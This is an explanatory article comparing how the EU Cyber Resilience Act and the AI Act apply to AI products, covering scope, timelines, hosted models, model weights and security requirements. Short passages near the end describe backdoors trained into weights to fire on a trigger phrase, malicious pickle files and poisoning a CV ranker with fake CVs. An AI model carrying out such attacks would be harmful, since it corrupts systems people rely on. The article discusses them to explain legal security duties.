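# AI as software under product-security law: the EU Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act compared

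## How EU product law came to cover AI software

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the AI Act set conditions for selling software, including AI software, in the European Union (EU). The CRA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems according to their intended use. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Both laws apply directly in every member state, and companies outside the EU must follow them when they sell into the EU.

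Many AI products fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. A camera with recognition software, for example, is both a connected product and an AI system. The two laws look alike because both use a method that the EU developed for physical goods such as toys, lifts and machines.

### The product-law method

Before the mid-1980s, authorities in Europe tended to write long technical rules for each kind of product. In 1985 they switched to a "New Approach", in which the law states only the result a product must achieve and technical standards supply the detail. A 2008 reform, the New Legislative Framework, added common rules on testing, marking and enforcement. In *The Cyber Resilience Act*, the legal scholar Pier Giorgio Chiara (2022) places the CRA in this tradition.

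The manufacturer of a baby monitor with a camera, Wi-Fi and a phone app, for example, starts by assessing the risks. A stranger might watch the video or use the camera to get into the household's other devices. The manufacturer then applies the CRA's essential cybersecurity requirements, in Annex I. The monitor must be sold without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and it must prevent unauthorised access. Annex I does not prescribe a password length or a particular encryption method. AI software must also meet its requirements, although it does not mention AI. The drafters wanted requirements that were "objective-oriented and technology-neutral", which is largely why a product law can cover a technology that changes every few months.

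Requirements this general are hard to test against, so the Commission asks the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write harmonised standards. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a product that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to show that its own solution meets the requirements. If the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that does not meet the request, the Commission may write "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

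The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the product meets the requirements. For most products the manufacturer can do this itself. The baby monitor faces stricter rules because the CRA lists baby monitoring systems as "important" products, in the same class as smart door locks and security cameras. Its manufacturer may do the assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable European certification scheme. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do assessments. If standards are late, manufacturers who would have assessed their own products must wait for an outside assessor. Under the CRA, member states must strive to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026 to avoid bottlenecks. Firewalls and other products in the next class up need outside assessment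 even where standards exist.

The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product's compliance, and puts the CE marking on the monitor. For a software-only product, the marking goes on the declaration or the accompanying website. On a self-assessed product, the CE marking is the manufacturer's own statement, although buyers sometimes take it for official approval. No public authority has examined the product in advance. The manufacturer can then sell the product throughout the EU, because member states cannot add their own cybersecurity conditions for the sale of a compliant product.

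Public authorities carry out market surveillance once products are on the market. They can demand the technical documentation, order a fix, or have the monitor withdrawn from sale or recalled. The CRA also provides for coordinated "sweeps" of product categories, and inspectors may buy products under a cover identity.

Traditional product law concentrates on the moment a product goes on sale. That works for a ladder but less well for a baby monitor, which can be secure when it is bought and open to attack a month later, after somebody finds a flaw in its software. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore also requires the manufacturer to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period after sale.

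### Insecure products and harmful uses

The Commission proposed the CRA on 15 September 2022. According to its recitals, products had widespread vulnerabilities and patchy security updates, and buyers knew too little to choose secure products or use them safely.

Chiara explains the first problem as a market failure. Consumers generally cannot judge how secure a digital product is and may not be willing to pay more for a more secure one, so manufacturers have little reason to invest in security. Some of the damage also falls on third parties. If attackers use a hijacked baby monitor to reach someone else's network, neither the monitor's maker nor its owner bears the full cost.

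EU law at the time covered product security piecemeal. Rules for medical devices and some radio equipment contained security requirements, and the Commission had proposed others for machinery and general consumer products, but no general security law covered software sold without hardware. As Chiara recounts, the trade association Digitaleurope wanted this standalone software left out of the CRA, arguing that it works independently of any particular physical product and does not suit the same legal treatment. The industry group Eurosmart and the consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC wanted the law to cover both standalone software and cloud services. The Commission chose the option that covered all software, arguing that only this would reach the entire digital supply chain, although online services were and remain a partial exception. If Digitaleurope had prevailed, much AI software would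 have stayed outside the CRA because it is distributed as a download without a device.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 for a different purpose, to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights from harmful AI while encouraging the technology's use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the risks behind the strictest rules: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, lack of transparency, and vulnerability to attack. Security is only one of these concerns, since a lending model can wrongly reject applicants without ever being hacked.

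### What triggers each law

The CRA covers a hardware or software product if its maker intends it to exchange data with other devices or a network, even indirectly, or can reasonably expect that users will connect it. It applies regardless of the product's function, with exceptions for products such as medical devices and cars, which have their own security rules.

Duties under the AI Act depend mainly on a system's intended use. The Act bans a short list of practices and places its heaviest requirements short of a ban on high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and systems that are certain regulated products or safety components of them. Transparency duties apply to some other systems, for instance to mark synthetic images as artificial. General-purpose AI models do not fit this scheme because nobody can list in advance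 what people will do with them, and their providers have duties whatever the eventual use.

Suppose a company sells text-analysis software that customers install on networked computers. One version helps novelists tidy their chapters, and another helps banks decide who gets a loan. The CRA sets the same essential requirements for both. The AI Act imposes very few duties on the novelists' version, but it classifies the banks' version as a high-risk system, with duties on data quality, human oversight and accuracy as well as security.

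The two laws are otherwise designed alike. Both are horizontal, meaning that they apply across industries, and both combine the product-law method with a ranking by risk. But they use the ranking differently. Chiara observed that the risk classes in the CRA proposal differed in their assessment procedure, and this is also true of the final law. Every product in scope must meet the essential requirements, and a higher class means a stricter check. Under the AI Act, the class determines whether most of the requirements apply at all. The maker of a harmless chatbot app can therefore have almost no duties under the AI Act but a full set of security duties under the CRA.

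The AI Act also explicitly protects fundamental rights, and some of its provisions require providers to consider risks to those rights. The CRA hardly mentions them, but there is a good case that it protects them too. Chiara argued in 2022 that insecure products endanger people's rights as well as their safety. Some requirements in the CRA's Annex I support this argument. Products must process only the data they need and let users permanently delete their data, which protects privacy as much as security.

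Article 57 of the CRA lets authorities act against a product that meets every CRA requirement but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk together with a risk to compliance with laws that protect fundamental rights. A data protection authority can order a company to stop processing data, but it cannot pull a product such as a baby monitor from the shelves, as a market surveillance authority can. It is unclear how often market surveillance authorities will use this power, since many are short of staff and money and have less practice than data protection authorities in judging questions of rights. The test in Article 57 is also narrower than the one in the matching provision of the AI Act, because it refers to compliance with rights-protecting laws rather than to fundamental rights themselves. Product inspectors may find the narrower test easier to apply.

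### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The CRA's dates have not changed since it was adopted, but the AI Act's have. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The dates below come from the current text of both laws and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

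| Date | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | | Enters into force |
| 10 December 2024 | Enters into force | |
| 2 February 2025 | | Bans on certain practices and AI literacy duties apply |
| 2 August 2025 | | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models apply |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on notified bodies apply | |
| 2 August 2026 | | General date of application, including most transparency duties |
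| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents applies | |
| 2 December 2026 | | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material applies; older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | | High-risk rules apply to listed uses (Annex III) |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties apply | |
| 2 August 2028 | | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

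The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses, originally due on 2 August 2026, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027. The European Union says that both the standards and the national enforcement authorities were late, and that going ahead anyway would have raised costs without good cause. The proposal had drawn objections, including from Peter Norwood of the advocacy group Finance Watch, who told Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deprive someone of a loan without their knowledge, and that consumers would bear the burden of the delay. Both the EU's reasoning and Norwood's objection seem right, because requirements are hard to follow without standards, but the delay leaves people who deal with high-risk systems without the protections written for them.

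As a side effect of the new timetable, high-risk systems for listed uses will face the AI Act's security requirements nine days before the CRA's, instead of 16 months before. For AI in regulated products, the order has reversed, and the CRA's requirements will apply nearly eight months before the AI Act's.

The laws also treat existing products differently. The CRA's requirements apply to each unit, so a baby monitor that reaches the market in January 2028 must comply even if the manufacturer has sold the same model since 2025. Under the AI Act, if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, identical units can go on sale afterwards without new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The CRA's reporting duty already covers products regardless of when they were sold.

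The Omnibus also changed how the AI Act relates to the laws for particular kinds of product, which Annex I of the Act lists in two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product's own law. For those in Section B, such as aircraft, few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and the sector's own rules are supposed to incorporate its requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, where the maker of an AI-controlled industrial robot will look for them. The CRA still applies to that robot if it can connect to another device or a network.

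For the products that remain in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a sector law already protects people at least as well as a given AI Act duty, so that the duty can be limited. The CRA contains a similar power for overlaps between its requirements and other EU rules. The new AI Act power does not cover overlaps with the CRA, because the CRA is not listed in Annex I. For those overlaps, the Omnibus only copied an existing CRA rule into the AI Act, under which meeting the CRA's security requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's.

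## When an AI system, model or online service is a regulated product

Suppose a company sells a recruitment program that employers install on their office computers. When an employer loads a batch of CVs, the program sends them to the company's server, where a language model ranks the applicants. The company made this model by fine-tuning (further training) an open-weight model on CVs that recruiters had already ranked. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets others download its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

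The installed program, the server software and the original weights can each have a different status under the CRA, and the AI Act divides them differently.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's scope test

The CRA covers hardware and software products made available on the EU market if their expected use includes a data connection and no exclusion applies.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates "products with digital elements". Each is a software or hardware product together with its remote data processing, which is roughly the maker's own server software that the product needs to work. Components that a company sells separately also count. Software counts even without a device, so the recruitment program qualifies, as does a speech-recognition library that other developers build into their apps.

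Parts that reach the customer separately can still be one product. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) gives the example of a fitness wearable whose measurements appear in a phone app. The customer gets the app from an app store, but the maker designed the two to work together, so they are a single product. By the same reasoning, smart glasses and the assistant app that answers the wearer's questions would be one product.

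Making a product available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The recitals list signs of commercial activity besides a price: charging more for technical support than it costs to provide, using the software as a platform for selling other services, and requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Many free AI apps require such data. A free assistant probably counts as commercial if people can use it only by letting its maker train on their conversations and those conversations contain personal data. Open-source software that its makers do not monetise is mostly outside the CRA.

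A company that makes a tool purely for its own use does not place it on the market, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). A bank that writes its own loan-scoring software and runs it on its own machines therefore has no CRA duties for it. Manufacturers may also release unfinished alpha and beta versions that do not comply with the CRA, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible notice of non-compliance. AI companies sometimes leave a "beta" or "preview" label on a product for many months while the public uses it, but the label alone will not exempt them.

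Unlike baby monitors, which each have their own date of placement on the market, all downloaded copies of a software version share one date. When a manufacturer first offers version 1.0 of a program online, the Commission treats it as having placed a practically unlimited number of copies on the market that day, so a copy downloaded a year later has the original date. A company could therefore first offer an AI program in November 2027 and go on selling that version in 2028 without meeting the CRA's main requirements, until it makes a substantial modification. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes one limit in the final guidance, which is that variants with different components, configurations or functions are distinct products.

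Almost any AI software passes the data-connection check, because an indirect connection is enough. In its FAQs, the European Commission counts even an offline text editor as connected, since it runs on an operating system that communicates with other devices. A language model that runs entirely on a laptop passes for the same reason. Devices that cannot connect to anything, such as a coffee machine with a control panel or a toy that plays recorded sounds, fail the check. A talking toy with a small built-in speech model and no radio or port would also fail.

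The main exclusions are:

- medical devices, including diagnostic ones
- motor vehicles, and most two- and three-wheelers
- products certified under EU aviation law
- marine equipment
- products that someone developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence, or designed specifically to process classified information.

Whether the CRA covers an AI product can depend on the limits of the Act's exclusions. Software that reads X-rays to diagnose patients is normally a medical device and so outside the CRA, but a hospital's recruitment software is covered. Most leisure drones need no aviation certificate, so a drone that uses AI to follow its owner can fall under the CRA. So can "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military applications. The CRA may also cover an aircraft part that has no aviation certificate of its own.

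### The AI Act's scope test

The AI Act does not require a data connection, and it applies whether or not the customer receives a copy of the software. Its main category is the AI system, a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference distinguishes AI systems from ordinary software under the Act. If the recruitment program only rejected applicants without a driving licence, using a rule that a person had written, it would not be an AI system, but the CRA would still cover it.

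Most of the duties that apply to an AI system depend on its intended use, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment, including systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates, so the CV ranker is high-risk. Systems for listed uses are exempt from this class if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their skills and work history is almost certainly profiling.

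The AI Act also covers general-purpose AI models. According to its recitals, a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A developer can place a general-purpose model on the market as a download, as a physical copy, inside a software library, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model over the internet. A company that puts its own general-purpose model into its own chatbot has duties for both. But a model that does one narrow job, such as finding cracks in photographs of bridges, is neither an AI system nor a general-purpose model when sold on its own.

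The AI Act also covers people and situations that the CRA leaves out. It applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use, so the bank's in-house loan scorer is a high-risk AI system even though the CRA does not cover it. It also binds deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work. An employer that buys the recruitment program must have a competent person oversee it and must tell applicants about its use. The CRA places duties on those who make, import, distribute or support products, but not on the customers who run them. The AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU if somebody uses their system's output in the EU. For example, it applies if a Canadian agency uses AI to rank CVs for an Irish employer and sends back a list of names, even though no software has entered the EU market.

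The AI Act has its own exclusions, mainly for military, defence and national security purposes and for systems that serve only scientific research. Private individuals who use AI for personal purposes are not deployers. The Act does not exclude medical devices, so it covers the X-ray software that the CRA leaves to medical-device law.

### Software the user obtains and software the user visits

A company can offer the same chatbot as a phone app or as a web page. The CRA applies to the app but generally not to the web page.

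The Commission drew this line most clearly in its final guidance of 27 July 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the guidance as treating software as a product with digital elements when the user obtains it and operates it on a system on the user's side. The guidance, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that remotely executed software "merely accessed by the user is not, on that basis alone, a product". Downloaded apps, browser extensions and apps that use web technology but are packaged to run on the user's device are covered. Ordinary websites and progressive web apps (websites that a user can pin to a home screen like an app) are not, unless they support the functions of a product that is itself covered.

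Recital 12 of the CRA supports this line by leaving cloud services, including software as a service (SaaS), to the NIS 2 Directive, which regulates the security of organisations rather than products. In its March draft, the European Commission wrote that each "download or remote access" creates a new copy for the user. A reader could have taken this to mean that opening a remote program was like buying one. The final wording makes that reading hard to defend.

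There is a decent practical case for treating installed software and web services differently. Installed software sits inside the customer's network, where a flaw can give an attacker a way in, and the customer may keep running an old version for years. A company that runs a web service can fix the flaw once for all users. But people type the same secrets into the web page as into the app, and a leak from the server harms them just as much. NIS 2 is only a partial substitute because it generally covers cloud providers only if they are medium-sized or larger. A start-up with ten employees, modest sales and a popular browser chatbot may therefore fall outside the security rules of both the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS 2 for that service, unless the AI Act's security rules apply.

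The technical line between a website and a product is also less clear than it sounds. The Commission concedes that websites run on the user's device "to a limited extent", but current browsers can do much more. A page can download a small language model and run it on the visitor's graphics chip, with no model on the server. The model could plausibly count as a product, because the user has obtained it and runs it on their own machine, or as part of a website, because it arrived through one, and websites are not regulated products.

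The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. National authorities will probably still follow the guidance, since they have little else to rely on.

### When a model on a server is part of the product

Remote software falls under the CRA when it is the "remote data processing" of a covered product. Three conditions must all hold:

- The processing takes place at a distance from the product.
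- Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
- The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or somebody else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

Orrick reports that, under the final guidance, "at a distance" typically means outside the user's own environment or outside the operational environment of the organisation that uses the product. A cloud server is the standard example. If an employer ran the CV-ranking server on its own premises, the ranking would probably no longer be remote. The server software would still fall under the CRA, because the employer would have obtained it and be running it on its own system.

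According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, the condition about functions covers any function, not only the main one, and a manual alternative does not automatically take a function outside the condition. An employer could sort the CVs by hand, but the ranking would remain a function of the program. In the March draft, the Commission excluded remote analysis of usage data for statistics or future product development, which serves only the manufacturer, because the product works without it.

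Orrick adds that the manufacturer's internal systems do not count as part of the product, such as personnel systems, the pipelines developers use to build and test software, and infrastructure for distributing security updates. Schutzwerk, working from the same guidance, treats a manufacturer's over-the-air update service as part of the product, so professional advisers already disagree about update servers. The computers that train a model are probably not part of the product, because they are more like a build pipeline than a product function. An attacker can still corrupt the product by tampering with the training data, so the manufacturer has to cover that risk in its risk assessment.

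Most AI cases depend on the condition about design and development. The European Commission explained in the draft that software is developed "under the responsibility" of the manufacturer only if a contractor builds it solely for that manufacturer and to its specifications, so that the manufacturer owns the result instead of licensing it. Who operates the software does not determine whether the condition is met.

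#### A model that the manufacturer hosts

If the maker of an assistant app trained its own model and runs it in the cloud, the software that runs the model is part of the product, and the CRA's essential requirements apply to it. This is because the model runs remotely, the maker developed it, and the assistant cannot answer without it. The same is true if the maker rents the computers.

The Commission's closest example is an industrial robot that sends camera images to a cloud service, which locates a part and returns commands to pick it up. The robot's manufacturer developed the service but rents the infrastructure, and the service counts as remote data processing. The Commission does not mention AI in the example, but a vision model would fit it. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unsigned independent guide, the final guidance also includes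 an industrial-robot case.

Releasing an app does not bring an AI company's whole data centre under the CRA. The product excludes the underlying hardware and the parts of the company's network that do not store or process data for the product's functions. The manufacturer must still assess the risks the hardware brings.

#### A model that an independent supplier hosts

The assistant's maker may instead have no model of its own and send each question through an API to a supplier that sells the same service to anyone. The assistant still cannot answer without the model, but its maker did not design or develop that model. In a matching example in the draft, a bank's app includes a customer-support chat that an outside company wrote and runs. The chat is necessary for one of the app's functions, but it is not remote data processing. The bank has to treat it like a third-party component by assessing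 the risks, limiting them through measures in the app itself, and carrying out due diligence on the supplier.

The supplier of a hosted model thus does not take on a manufacturer's duties merely because other companies' products call the model. The essential requirements can apply to the model server behind one phone assistant but only as far as the API for another assistant that looks identical to the user.

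A hosted model might still be regulated through the client library that its supplier commonly distributes, a small piece of code that developers install to call the API. If the supplier makes the library available commercially, the library is a software product, and it needs the supplier's own model service to work. All three conditions then seem to hold, and the hosted model would be the library's remote data processing. This would undo much of the exclusion for independent services. The Commission presumably does not intend that, but nothing in the wording clearly prevents it. Recital 11 treats a service as remote data processing when a mobile app reaches it through an API and the same company developed both.

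#### Somebody else's model on the manufacturer's server

The recruitment program falls between these two cases because its maker runs the server, but another company trained the model that performs most of the program's tasks.

The better view is that the server software is remote data processing, with the open-weight model as a component inside it. In the draft, the Commission describes a manufacturer that runs an application on a cloud provider's platform. An application that the manufacturer "created or acquired" can qualify as remote data processing, and the manufacturer then owes due diligence for third-party components, such as an operating system. A downloaded model seems to be another such component, and the recruitment company has also fine-tuned it and written the software around it.

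The answer would probably change if the company used a supplier's fine-tuning service instead. Some suppliers let customers adjust a proprietary model with their own data, but keep the model and host the adjusted version themselves. The Commission's draft excludes services that a manufacturer merely licenses, including "slightly modified versions" of a standard offering, and a model with some extra training on CVs may count as one. The company could therefore take the ranking model out of its product, for CRA purposes, by moving it to a supplier. This looks like a loophole, but it also reflects who controls the model, because customers of a hosted service often cannot inspect and repair the model as its host can.

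A manufacturer that hosts its own model may fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS 2. *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomes most of the final text but objects that it leaves the overlap between the two regimes unresolved, so cloud services could face duplicate duties. A small company that offers its chatbot only through a browser may fall under neither.

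### Whether a file of model weights is software

Whether model weights are software matters mainly when a company sells them by themselves, because the CRA covers separately sold components only if they are hardware or software. A manufacturer that builds a model into a product must secure the whole product either way. The CRA defines software as the part of a digital system made of "computer code", but doesn't define that term.

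On a narrow reading, weights are data. In its March draft, the Commission took computer code to mean machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language and a computer compiles or interprets. The final guidance also includes both, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Machine code and source code consist of instructions, but a language model's weights file is a long list of numbers. The file does nothing until a separate program, the inference engine, uses those numbers in calculations on the user's text. The CRA's recitals also distinguish software from data, referring to "software and data" that people share openly. The AI Act's recitals use the phrase "software and data, including models", which leaves unclear whether a model is software or data.

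Under the broader reading, weights are like a Python script, which also does nothing until an interpreter runs it, and the Commission accepts that interpreted code is software. The case for weights is arguably stronger than for many scripts, because inference engines are fairly generic. The same engine can run a model that translates poetry and a model that ranks CVs, and nearly all the differences between them are in the weights. The CRA's purpose also supports this reading, since its drafters wanted to improve security throughout the supply chain, including in components. An attacker can train a backdoor into weights so that the model behaves normally until it receives a certain phrase, and a buyer cannot find the backdoor by reading the weights. It would be odd for the CRA to cover a short script that loads the model but not the file that contains the backdoor.

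The broader reading is hard to limit. A price list also changes what a program does, but nobody thinks it is software. A supporter could answer that programmers wrote the function that uses the price list, whereas the weights replace a function that programmers would otherwise have written. This answer works well for a large neural network but less well for a credit-scoring table of twelve numbers, which also contains a decision rule learned from data. There is no obvious size at which a table counts as code.

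The narrow reading could make the CRA's scope depend on a model's file format. Many developers have distributed models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model's numbers when somebody opens the file. An attacker can add instructions that will also run. The newer safetensors format was designed to remove this danger by holding only numbers and descriptions of them. On this reading, the pickle file contains computer code and the safetensors file does not, so a seller could leave the CRA's scope by choosing safetensors. That would encourage sellers to use the safer format, but the choice of format has little to do with whether the model itself is secure.

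Neither the CRA's definition nor the Commission's published explanation of "computer code" mentions model weights, and no court or authority appears to have decided whether they are covered. After the spring consultation, the Commission discussed guidance in its CRA expert group on how the CRA and the AI Act interact, but Orrick reports that such guidance remains only a possibility. Although the CRA's wording better supports excluding weights, the Court of Justice gives considerable importance to a law's purpose, which here better supports including them. A company that sells only model weights therefore cannot safely assume that it falls outside the CRA.

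Many sellers do not need to settle whether model weights alone are software, because a commercial model download often includes code to load and run the model, and that code is software on any reading. If the weights are necessary for the package to do what the seller promises, they are part of the product, just as the Commission treats a printer and its drivers as one product.

### Five cases under both laws

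A browser-only chatbot falls under the AI Act but not the CRA. It is an AI system, so its provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and the company behind a general-purpose model has separate duties for the model. The chatbot's legal status can change even if the model stays the same. If the provider releases a phone app, the server software that answers the app becomes remote data processing under the CRA. If an employer uses the chatbot to rank job applicants, a use the provider never intended, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act.

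**An installed assistant that calls its maker's cloud model** falls under both laws. The CRA covers the app and the server software that runs the model. The AI Act mostly imposes transparency duties, unless the maker intends the assistant for a high-risk use or the model is general-purpose.

**Downloadable weights sold alone** are the unsettled case. If the model is general-purpose, the AI Act applies to its provider, and the CRA also applies if weights are software. If the model has one narrow job, the AI Act does not cover it as a product in its own right, and whether the CRA does depends on whether weights count as "computer code". A bridge-crack detector sold this way could be subject to the CRA's full set of security requirements or to neither law.

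**A household robot** that connects to Wi-Fi falls under the CRA, along with its phone app and any cloud service its manufacturer developed for its vision or planning. A robot that qualifies as a medical device, such as some used for rehabilitation at home, is excluded. If the robot uses AI, the AI Act also applies, but the risk class is harder to determine. The AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, provided that law requires a third-party assessment. Software that stops a robot arm from hitting a child might meet these conditions, but software that maps a living room for a robot vacuum cleaner seldom will. If the robot counts as machinery, its high-risk requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation.

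**The recruitment program** almost certainly falls under both laws. Under the CRA, its maker is the manufacturer of a product that consists of the installed program and the ranking software on the server, including the fine-tuned model. Under the AI Act, the maker is the provider of a high-risk system, and each employer that uses it is a deployer. The developer of the original model has AI Act duties if the model is general-purpose. Whether it has CRA duties depends on whether weights are software and whether the developer makes money from them. If the maker replaced the installed program with a web page for uploading CVs, the CRA would generally no longer apply, but the AI Act's requirements would not change.

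| Which law applies | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both laws | Installed assistant with its maker's cloud model; connected household robot with AI; recruitment program with its ranking server | The customer obtains a connected product that contains an AI system |
| CRA only | Installed program that filters CVs by handwritten rules; commercial library for running models | It is connected software, but neither an AI system nor a general-purpose model |
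| AI Act only | Browser-only chatbot; bank's in-house loan scorer; X-ray software that is a medical device | It is an AI system, but the CRA leaves out remote services, own use and medical devices |
| Neither law | Website that filters CVs by handwritten rules | It contains no AI, and the user only visits it |
| Unsettled: general-purpose weights sold alone | Language model as a bare file | Both laws if weights are software, otherwise the AI Act only |
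| Unsettled: narrow-purpose weights sold alone | Bridge-crack detector as a bare file | CRA only if weights are software, otherwise neither law |

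## What security each law demands of an AI product

The recruitment program must meet two sets of security requirements because it is both a connected product and a high-risk AI system. Annex I Part I of the CRA lists the security properties that every covered product must have when it goes on sale. Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems and deals with accuracy and robustness as well as security. A robust system keeps working acceptably when something goes wrong, such as a hardware fault or an unusual input.

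### The requirements compared

| Subject | CRA, Annex I Part I | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level | Appropriate cybersecurity based on the risks (point 1) | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |
| Known flaws | No known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale (2a) | No ban on sale, but resilience against people who exploit vulnerabilities |
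| Default settings | Secure by default, with a way to reset the product (2b) | No specific rule |
| Updates | Security updates must be possible, and automatic by default where applicable (2c) | Measures to respond to and resolve AI-specific attacks, where appropriate |
| Access control | Authentication or similar controls, and reports of possible unauthorised access (2d) | Resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance |
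| Confidentiality | Protection of data, for example by state-of-the-art encryption (2e) | Measures against confidentiality attacks, where appropriate |
| Integrity | Protection of data, commands, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised (2f) | Measures against data poisoning and model poisoning, where appropriate |
| Data minimisation | Only the data the product needs for its purpose (2g) | No specific rule |
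| Availability | Essential functions must withstand incidents, including attempts to overload them (2h) | Resilience against errors and faults, for example through backup plans |
| Effect on others | As little disruption as possible to other devices and networks (2i) | No specific rule |
| Attack surface | As few ways in for an attacker as possible (2j) | No specific rule |
| Damage limitation | Techniques that reduce the impact of an incident (2k) | Measures to control AI-specific attacks, where appropriate |
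| Logging | Records of relevant internal activity, with an opt-out for the user (2l) | Nothing in Article 15, but Article 12 requires automatic logs |
| Deletion | A secure and easy way to remove all data and settings for good (2m) | No specific rule |
| Deceptive inputs | No specific rule | Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate |
| Accuracy | No rule | Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use |
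| Feedback loops | No rule | Measures against biased outputs that influence later inputs, if the system keeps learning |

Most of the requirements the CRA lists concern ordinary software security. Article 15 of the AI Act addresses much of this in a single sentence about resisting unauthorised third parties, but it is more specific about attacks on the model.

Both lists are flexible. The detailed requirements in point 2 of the CRA's list apply "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. A manufacturer can leave one out if it justifies this in the technical documentation. In its FAQs, the European Commission gives the example of a product that is not meant to process personal data and so might need no specific measures to protect such data. The Commission also accepts that the manufacturer of a consumer product can typically assume less capable attackers than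 the manufacturer of a product for critical infrastructure, which may have to withstand hackers working for a state. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, and it requires measures against AI-specific attacks only "where appropriate".

The rule on secure defaults matters most for AI products that can take actions. An assistant that can read email, browse the web and run code would probably have to ship with the riskiest of these functions switched off, or require confirmation before each use. In the Commission's example, the maker of a microcontroller (a small chip that runs a device) may have to ship it with the network interfaces disabled. A customer who builds the chip into another product may enable them, and the chip's maker is responsible only for the settings it delivered. By the same logic, the maker of a toolkit for building AI agents might have to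 ship it with code execution disabled.

The attack surface of an AI product includes everything the model reads. A CV ranker that accepts only plain text has a smaller attack surface than one that opens PDF files and follows the links in them. Language models also use a lot of computing power on long inputs, so an attacker could stall the ranking server with a few thousand enormous CVs. The CRA requires the manufacturer to guard against this kind of attack on availability. Article 15 of the AI Act deals more with what the employer sees when the ranking fails. A reasonable fallback would be an unranked list of applicants with a warning, rather than a ranking based on half of each CV.

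The two laws could conflict over logging. The CRA lets users opt out of security monitoring, but the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and employers that use them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. The recruitment company can avoid the problem by keeping two logs and letting the employer switch off only the one that the AI Act does not require.

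Deletion is harder. If a phone keyboard fine-tunes a small model on the user's messages, deleting the messages does not delete what the model learned from them, although restoring the original weights would. If a company has trained one shared model on many customers' data, removing one customer's contribution may require retraining it. The CRA requires a way to remove "all data and settings", but does not settle whether information absorbed into a model's weights counts as the user's data.

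The CRA does not require accuracy. A recruitment program that nobody can hack but that ranks applicants almost at random could meet the CRA's security requirements. Under the AI Act, its provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. If the program also keeps learning from the employer's hiring decisions, its rankings will influence the data it learns from, since employers mostly interview the people at the top of the list. The provider must remove or reduce the risk that an early bias reinforces itself this way.

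### The attacks that Article 15 names

Article 15 lists four kinds of attack and "model flaws". The list is useful even for products outside the high-risk class because it shows where a general software-security law fits AI well or badly.

**Data poisoning** is tampering with the data a model learns from. An attacker might add a few hundred fake CVs to the recruitment company's training set, all from graduates of one college with top marks, so the model learns to favour that college. The CRA's integrity requirement clearly applies if the program keeps learning after sale, because the training data is then data that the product processes. If the attacker tampered with the data earlier, on the computers where the company trained the model, the requirement applies less clearly, because those computers are probably not part of the product.

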